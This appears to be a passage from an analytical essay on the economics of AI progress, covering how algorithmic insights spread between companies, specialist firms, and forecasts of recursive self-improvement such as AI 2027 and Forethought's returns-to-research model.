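| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |

Two changes account for 88 per cent of a total gain of about 3,360 times, measured on a logarithmic scale because the savings multiply. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times as large as this total.

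The extrapolation is long, because the largest network in these experiments had only 29 million adjustable numbers. Varying the measured difference between the two designs by a quarter changed the totals, but the same two inventions still accounted for most of the gain. A more serious limit is that outsiders can't test inventions that companies have kept secret. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out improvements in data.

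This evidence suggests that progress in network design has come in larger jumps than Hanson expected from his own years as an AI researcher. But he stopped in the early 1990s, when computers were far less powerful, and on those machines even the transformer might have looked like a modest improvement.

This is a problem for a small specialist, because an invention that would improve efficiency by a factor of several hundred at full scale may look ordinary in a small test. Some useful inventions might even make small models worse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a partial solution. Researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their companies were scaling up, in which case a firm with a fixed stock of chips might look for different methods and find them.

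Progress in data looks more like Hanson's many small choices. In a September 2026 article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. Better text reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, while better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The improvements in text came from collecting more of the web and from better ways of choosing which pages to keep. One way to choose is to train a small program to predict which pages will help a model most.

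These models were also small. Larger ones may benefit less from careful filtering, because they have room to learn from poor text as well as good. But Epoch AI thinks that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and much of the rest from a few inventions that matter more at large scale.

### How fast insights spread

If much of a field's progress comes from a few large insights, one company can get far ahead by keeping them to itself. No company did this with the two largest insights in AI. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer in 2017, and all of them had left the company by 2023, several to start AI companies. DeepMind published its method for dividing a computing budget between model size and training data. Kaplan, whose earlier method it replaced, had already left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. California, where many AI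 companies are based, does not generally enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

Companies have published less since then, but their secrets can still be short-lived. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI didn't explain in detail how it had trained o1, but the release showed that the approach worked, which was one of the most useful facts to know. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several tests, and published its method.

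A rival can also match some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The rival doesn't need to discover how the original developer produced those abilities. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability.

Epoch AI has measured how long outsiders wait for models comparable to the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It counted a closed model as clearly better if the open one beat it in fewer than 5 per cent of simulated repeats of the scoring. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed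 model's.

Epoch AI found that open models were an average of three months behind the leading models from January 2023 to October 2025. The lag is longer in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber security in October 2026. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a test of following furniture assembly from photographs.

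A lag of four months doesn't show how long insights take to leak, because rivals could have made the same discovery independently, distilled the closed model, or spent more on chips. The true gap may also be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models. If a company uses a model in its own research for three months before releasing it, and an open equivalent appears four months after the release, the open model is seven months behind. Comparing open and closed models also doesn't measure how far one closed company leads another, which matters more for a single organisation's advantage.

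If every insight spread immediately, companies using the same computing power at the same time would get about the same results. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tested this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They predicted each model's score on a test of academic knowledge from its computing power, its release date and the company that made it. The company accounted for 14 to 34 per cent of the differences in score, depending on which models they included.

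Some companies seem to know things that others don't, but the size of their advantage varies oddly. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. Microsoft trained many of its small models largely on text written by larger models, and the estimate leaves out the computing power that went into those larger models. Even within a company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom. Much of the advantage may therefore be specific to particular models rather than a lasting skill that the company applies to everything it makes.

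### Do past wins help future ones?

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to computing power, and much less to secret techniques. Their estimates imply that DeepSeek's 2.3-fold advantage would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 57 per cent, while the nearly 5,000-fold growth in the top model's computing power over the period would raise it to about 95 per cent.

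This gives past winners an advantage that depends on money. A successful model brings in revenue and investment, which pay for chips to train the next one. But customers may not stay long enough for the advantage to grow. In a discussion that Epoch AI published, one participant worried that AI companies have "so little moat" that as soon as one makes a better model, everyone switches to it.

Computing power and technique are also harder to separate than these estimates suggest. A company can't make good use of 5,000 times as many calculations just by buying chips, because very large training runs can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long. The Dwarkesh Podcast article argues that research on model design helped mainly by removing such obstacles, which let companies use more computing power. In a statistical model, the resulting gains count as gains from computing power, even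 though few companies knew how to achieve them.

Some of this knowledge is hard for others to use. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives examples of advances that might not spread, including secrets, private data, and innovations that work only with one company's combination of models, chips and agent software. A method for recovering from chip failures in one company's data centre may be of little use in another's. According to the paper, such advantages could make developers with small budgets catch up much more slowly, but those developers would still catch up eventually as long as some progress is shared.

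### Large teams and trade

A company that wants to avoid depending on others has to do more of the work itself. In the passage Tomasik quotes, Anders Sandberg argues that growing specialisation makes this harder because it sets a minimum size for a project. A small group would have to grow to hire the experts it lacks.

In *The Specialization of Scientists*, Borjas and Doran found support for his premise in about two million papers by 221,843 scientists. Those who began their careers in 1975 contributed to 40 per cent fewer areas in their first thirty years than those who began in 1945. A project that needs knowledge of 60 areas would take six scientists if each covered ten areas, but ten scientists if each covered six.

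Still, the *‘small groups’ directory* collects cases in which tightly connected circles had surprisingly large effects, often by finding easy gains that earlier generations had missed. It leaves out the many small groups that achieved little, so it can't show how often this happens. The transformer is a similar case, but its eight inventors had Google's chips and software. A few people can produce a large insight if they can use the many small insights of others.

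AI could weaken Sandberg's argument, because one language model contains some knowledge of almost every field. A specialist company might then need only a few people and many copies of a model. But the copies would still have to divide the work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second factory can double the output of cars, while a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing.

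In the 2009 Foresight Institute essay *Singularity, part 3*, J. Storrs Hall argued that an AI as capable as one person would do far better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware than to try to improve itself alone. He estimated that 30,000 people were working on AI and assumed that together they improved it at the pace of Moore's law. Working alone, the AI would add one thirty-thousandth of that, or about 0.002 per cent a year, and would need roughly 35,000 years to double its abilities.

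Hall adds that the AI could not escape this by first becoming good at designing chips, since Intel would be improving too. If it did become an expert chip designer, he argues, it should sell its designs and buy better software with the proceeds. He says his conclusion would hold even if 300 researchers could do the work of his 30,000. He also doubts that an AI could be far better at large-scale programming than at other tasks, because such programming draws on the full range of mental abilities.

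Hall argues against solitary improvement, but his argument allows for rapid progress by many AI systems together. In another example, all 30,000 researchers hand over their jobs to AI copies and use their salaries to pay for the computers. Within ten years, the copies do the work of about five billion people. Hall considered this an upper limit because some part of the process would probably improve more slowly and hold up the rest.

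A large AI company today is closer to the second example, because it can run many thousands of copies of a model at once. It still trades much as Hall expected. Most AI companies buy chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures, so a better chip usually reaches several competitors. But trade keeps competitors at a similar level only when the most useful inputs are for sale. Hall's AI can buy whatever it needs, while a company that keeps its best model for its own research leaves rivals unable to buy it.

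### Companies that already specialise

MosaicML, founded in 2021, came close to being a specialist in insights that improve AI. It looked for ways to train networks more cheaply, gave away much of the software, and sold a service that customers used to train their own models, so it could be useful without building the world's best model. The data company Databricks bought it in 2023 for about $1.3 billion, so its insights made money but it did not stay independent.

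Some newer start-ups aim to automate the search for improvements. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate chip design. They previously led Google's work on AlphaChip, a program that arranges blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips, although outside researchers have disputed how much better it is than existing tools. A better design tool could help many chip makers, but they would still need a factory to manufacture the chips.

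Recursive Superintelligence, whose founders include the AI researcher Richard Socher, aims more broadly to automate AI research itself. This resembles Hanson's UberTool more closely than selling a design tool does. Such a company would need a lot of computing power, or a partner that has it, to turn its results into a better large model.

Weco AI's automatically rewritten research agent provides more detailed public evidence of what a small company can do without training a large model. But Weco relied on models from Anthropic and Google, and either company could build a similar search itself.

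Suppliers of training data, such as Scale AI and Surge AI, have a more established business. They pay people to write examples, grade answers and set difficult problems. Patel (2026) argues in *The sample efficiency black hole* that recent progress has come more from wider and better data than from models that learn more from each example. If so, the suppliers provide one of the most important inputs. But the laboratories train the models and see the results, so they usually learn more than the suppliers do about which data helped.

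Suppliers also have to persuade customers that their secrets are safe, because the data a laboratory orders reveals a good deal about what it is trying to improve. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. Google and OpenAI, which had both been customers, soon moved to cut back their work with Scale AI.

Other companies sell training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build them to teach models skills such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Mechanize, a start-up founded by former Epoch AI researchers, builds environments for software engineering.

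Training of this kind has become a major source of progress. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o. For 18 months OpenAI's gains came from further training, particularly by trial and error. Environments can be cheap to build compared with a large model, so a small company can specialise in building them. But an environment doesn't improve AI until someone with enough chips trains a model in it, and it loses much of its value once models can do its tasks.

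Low-level code, which controls how chips carry out a network's calculations, is easier to test because an engineer can measure a faster version in minutes on a single chip. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention, which speeds up a central calculation in transformers by moving less data in and out of the chip's memory. It gives the same result as the slower method, so any developer could adopt it without retraining a model. The team released the code, which soon became standard. Companies have tried to sell similar speedups, and Nvidia bought two such companies, Deci and OctoAI, in 2024. Large laboratories can also do the work themselves. Google, for example, used its AlphaEvolve system to speed up part of Gemini's training.

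### What a specialist could keep

Specialists can produce many valuable insights, particularly where tests need few resources. They can make code faster on one chip, filter text and check the effect on a small model, or build an environment for a trade they know well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom the Dwarkesh Podcast article cites, notes that automated researchers could test many improvements in data by trial and error. That would help specialists at first but would also let their customers do without them.

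An insight is harder to keep secret if the company has to sell it. A buyer can study a faster piece of code, and a rival can often work out a new architecture from a few hints. Data are easier to protect, since knowing that a company has 10,000 expert solutions to engineering problems doesn't give anyone the solutions. But once the company sells the data, the customer shares the advantage.

The insights a company can most easily keep to itself are those it uses without showing anyone, such as a record of which large experiments failed or a way to keep its training runs stable. Only companies that do large training runs have many of these insights. To get them, a specialist would need its own models and chips, which would make it another large laboratory.

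Small gains alone give such a laboratory little protection, because most of them probably come from the people who build and use a thing, as IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* argues. The laboratory's best chance of a long lead would be to find something as important as the transformer and use it internally before anyone else guessed it was possible.

Insights that improve AI are hard to keep secret when humans do the research, because a few researchers can take them to a competitor. AI systems doing the research would not resign and start companies, so a laboratory that relied on them could share its findings with fewer people. But a thief who copied the model's weights could take much of the laboratory's research skill at once.

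## What would follow if an AI excelled only at AI research?

Some of the best-known forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on an AI that can take over the work of a leading AI company's researchers. The forecasters measure this AI by its skill at AI research and expect its other abilities to catch up soon afterwards, an important prediction that may be wrong.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

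In April 2025 a small group of forecasters published AI 2027, a story about an imaginary company whose AI systems take over its research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the estimates behind the story's final part, which has four stages.

The first is a superhuman coder, which they assume arrives in March 2027. It does all the programming in AI research at least as well as the company's best programmer and 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher. People still choose the experiments. A superhuman AI researcher can also make those choices, and does so as well as the best human researcher. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the margin that separates the best human researcher from the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals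 at every mental task.

For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long humans without AI would need to reach the next stage with the same chips. They then guessed how many times faster AI would make software research.

| Stage | Speed-up from AI | Time humans alone would need to reach the next stage | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
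| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

This stage, which is 19 years of work at human speed, would take a little under four months because the speed-up climbs from 25 to 250 times along the way. At a constant 25 times human speed, it would take about nine months.

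The 19 years are based on the assumption that equal steps in skill require equal percentage increases in the total research done so far. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that automating a median researcher takes about ten years' worth of research and reaching the best human level takes five more, which increases the total by half. The next step in skill is twice as large, so the total has to grow by half twice, from 15 years to about 34.

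The speed-ups are far smaller than the number of copies suggests, because all the copies share the same chips. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this cuts their hourly progress to 22 per cent, which leaves a speed-up of about 7. They multiply this by 3 because there are 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 because all of them are as good as the best. They then roughly halve the result to 26, because copies of one system have the same blind spots. The factor of 2.5 is based on the answers of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

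The last stage matters most if the AI is a specialist. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect many of the skills of a superb AI researcher to transfer to other fields, so they add only a modest amount of work for mastering everything else. If this stage needed four times as much research as they think, it would still take only about eight months instead of two, because AI would be doing the research hundreds of times faster than people could. So even a very specialised AI would not change their forecast much, provided that more research is all it needs to broaden its abilities.

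They acknowledge that this is uncertain. Their 80 per cent range for artificial superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and three outside forecasters expected the second stage to take a year. In December 2025 they replaced the whole model.

### Returns to research

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models a single stage, which begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that the company gets no more chips. The paper estimates a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of progress, at the recent pace, would then fit into one year, and a 20 per cent chance that ten years would.

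In the median case, progress on software immediately becomes eight times faster. Whether it then speeds up further depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

Suppose the number of chips is fixed and the AI does all the research. Each time its software becomes twice as good, the same chips do twice as much research in a month. But improvements also get harder to find, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Together these give

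next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, and a workforce twice as large finishes it in 0.89 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 10.7 and 9.5. If r is 0.7, the next two take about 16.2 and 21.7 months, and progress keeps slowing. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

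The pace of progress depends as much on the initial speed-up as on r, so an r slightly above 1 doesn't by itself make progress sudden. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the formula allows unlimited doublings within about nine years. If the first doubling took one month, that would shrink to about nine months.

Progress accelerates more slowly in Forethought's full model, because it accounts for researchers getting in one another's way and for the fixed supply of chips. With the model's median values, the three doublings would take 12, 11.6 and 11.2 months. The value of r also falls steadily as software approaches the limit of what the hardware allows. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to that limit.

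Forethought reaches its median of 1.2 through a series of adjustments. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research. Forethought raises this figure to 2.8 because better training also makes models more capable, and then to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. It then cuts the figure to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick up the easy gains that each larger generation of hardware makes possible, and finally to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. Without the first adjustment, the same steps give about 0.6.

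Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates imply an r of about 4. They think measuring efficiency misses abilities that older methods could never have produced with any amount of computing power. For example, they say the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and never play as well as the best chess programs.

### When only part of a gain carries over

The formula assumes that an AI with software twice as good gets twice as much research done. Forethought makes this true by defining a doubling of software as an improvement that speeds up AI research as much as having twice as many copies would. But developers usually measure software by how little compute a model needs to reach a given score, and a gain on that measure may improve the model's research skill less.

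A second number, the carry-over s, shows what difference this makes. It is an illustration of the problem and not part of either forecast. If s is 1, research output doubles whenever software does, and if s is 0, it doesn't change. The formula becomes

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − s)

Progress then accelerates only if s × r is more than 1. With r at 1.2, the same value that produced an acceleration before, and s at 0.7, the product is 0.84. Progress therefore slows, and successive doublings take about 12, 13.2 and 14.4 months.

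Separability can shift the forecast in either direction through its effect on s. If skill at AI research is separable, a company can target that skill directly, and the carry-over could stay near 1 even if the AI learned nothing about law or medicine. But a separable skill gains less from improvements aimed elsewhere. A method that makes a model better at reading images would also help its research if both relied on one general ability, but otherwise it might not help at all.

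If skill at making AI smarter can't be separated from general intelligence, it can improve only as fast as the broad abilities it depends on. The loop of AI improving AI would then slow down whenever one of those abilities needed something that software research can't provide, such as a doctor's experience with patients.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models such a specialist by dividing an AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which produce most of the economic value. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the AI's usefulness to most businesses hardly changed. The researchers consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it mainly in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. An AI might solve famous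 mathematical problems while still making slow progress in messier jobs.

Acceleration from a narrow skill could also be short-lived. For example, if the code that runs a network on its chips already uses half of their capacity, an AI that improves the code can at most double the network's speed. After that, the AI has to improve something else, which it may not be skilled at.

### Too few chips for the ideas

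AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and a sudden supply of automated researchers would not bring more of it. Suppose research depends on labour and computing power as follows:

research = labour^(1/3) × computing power^(2/3)

If computing power is fixed, a company needs eight times as much labour to double its research. An r of 1.4 measured while both labour and computing power were growing would then fall below 0.5. Forethought gives the two inputs equal weight, so four times the labour doubles research. If the inputs are poor substitutes for each other, the limit is tighter than either formula suggests.

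In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how well labour can replace computing power by looking at how AI companies had responded to changes in the relative price of the two. One version of their model suggested that labour is a good substitute. A second, which assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, suggested that it is a very poor one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped to write, calls the findings inconclusive.

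One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a training method needs half as much, a company can run twice as many tests of the same size. Forethought adds that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems that used less than a thousandth of its computing power.

This works only for improvements that show up at small scale, and the transformer's advantage grew with size. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case:

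capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and computing power) × computing power

If algorithm quality and computing power both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling algorithm quality alone doesn't change capability, but doubling both raises it to 40,000. In that world, automated researchers could produce many excellent designs that their company had too few chips to use.

A better reply, from Kokotajlo and Lifland, is that an AI can choose more useful experiments. If the experiments it chooses are three times as useful, research goes three times as fast on the same chips. Amdahl's law doesn't limit this gain, because a better choice makes the other steps more productive without speeding them up. But the reply depends on superhuman research taste, which a specialist that was only a brilliant programmer would not have.

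Training runs also take time. Forethought suggests dividing any gain in efficiency between better models and shorter runs. If efficiency improved 30-fold, a company could shorten a two-month run to about 20 days and still use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable.

Even so, the length of each cycle limits how fast AI can improve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares how much each gain in AI's research ability adds to later research with how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If the ratio of the two is 1.5 and each new model takes six months, a small advance can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year. More researchers or chips could bring growth closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher ratio could raise it.

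### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth could last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, so the same effort brings smaller improvements. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

The number r already accounts for the first problem. Ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1, as long as the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce. This has happened in computer hardware, where chip makers needed ever more researchers but the cost of computing still halved five to seven times for each doubling of total research spending, according to estimates that Forethought cites but thinks may be too high.

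Thorstad's second point is harder to answer because it concerns s. Suppose each doubling of software adds the same amount to an AI's research output, so that output rises from 1 unit to 2, 3 and then 4, instead of 2, 4 and then 8. The carry-over then shrinks with every doubling, and the loop eventually fizzles whatever the value of r.

But gains that are steady on one scale can multiply on another. Each 400 rating points a chess player gains multiplies their odds against the same opponent by about ten. Nobody knows whether gains in research are steady or multiply in this way.

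Past data won't easily settle the value of r. The estimates Forethought collects range from 0.8 for chess programs to about 4 for computer algorithms in general, though Forethought puts little trust in the higher figure. The value for image recognition could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. Such estimates often measure effort by the number of researchers in a field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. They also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so they can't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

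Experiments could test this directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare what they achieve. Using AI systems for the labour would make this cheaper. A company could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still. But the managers' answers would be guesses, and programmers have misjudged how much AI helps them.

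### Can a specialist learn the rest in a data centre?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies that this would soon produce an AI superb at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep raising its test scores without getting much better at the work the tests are meant to represent.

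Reed argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the internet contains writing about the work but no record of people doing it. Programming is the main exception, because the code people share is the work itself. Reed jokes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B", a round of investment in a young company. He compares training a model on writing about a job to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. He says Claude writes well about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

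The usual answer is that better algorithms will learn from less data. Reed replies that learning a thousand times more from each example doesn't help if nobody has recorded any relevant data. He also doubts that simulations can replace the missing data, because an AI that doesn't yet understand a job can't tell whether its simulation of the job is accurate. Reed says that even in programming, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test.

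Some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can look up how customers will respond to a product they haven't been offered, because many of them don't know yet. Reed borrows this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge that no central planner could collect. An AI would therefore have to work in the economy to become good at most jobs, which takes time and money.

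This argument is strong for selling, negotiating and politics, but weaker for mathematics and parts of engineering, where calculation can check much of the work. It also applies less to an AI that learns quickly on the job. A good doctor or manager starts with little experience of a new hospital or company and learns what they need within months. If an AI that specialised in AI research invented a method that let machines learn as well as people do, it could start most jobs knowing little about them and still master them soon afterwards.

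Reed thinks the specialist couldn't develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But a company could test it on many problems kept out of training, including unfamiliar games, obscure programming languages and old scientific data whose results are known. A method that learned all of these quickly might still fail at diplomacy, but it would probably help with many other jobs.

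His argument also bears more on secrecy than on speed. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users could collect a lot of experience in a few months if its customers agreed to share it. But the public would then see the AI working in many jobs before it became superhuman at them. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, by contrast, almost all the progress could happen inside one company.

### Has AI sped up AI progress?

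So far the measured acceleration is much smaller than the one in either forecast. Anthropic has said it found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR estimates that the company's benchmark scores rose about twice as fast as before. The two findings may not conflict, because one year at double the old pace need not be a sustained change. Even a doubling is well below the fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a superhuman coder.

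Faster progress alone doesn't show that AI has started a self-sustaining loop of improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that a company can speed up by buying chips or hiring people while the loop stays weak. A loop that has just become self-sustaining can also look like ordinary progress for some time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, tries to measure this feedback loop. It assumes an r of 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also tripled. It calculates that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15 per cent more productive.

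To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, while 15 per cent per point would have multiplied productivity more than ninefold. In the earlier illustration, 9 per cent corresponds to an s of about 0.6. If r is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two would take about 16 and 21 months.

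The researchers think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the loop even weaker. The figure also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But the researchers also think the gain per point is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current gain.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year, which covers every stage of building a model. If that is right and research inputs still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, so the same 9 per cent would be enough.

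Forecasts differ partly because they are about different things. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple in speed by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His estimate could be consistent with either of the lower ones, because an AI might build its successor but not much faster than people would have.

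Measurements from a single company could also miss a feedback loop that runs through several companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that improvements which spread between organisations can sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. Suppose each gain in research ability at one of two similar companies leads to a further gain 0.8 times as large there and 0.3 times as large at its rival. Neither company could sustain the acceleration alone, because 0.8 is less than 1, but the combined further gain is 1.1 times the original, so the two would keep speeding each other up.
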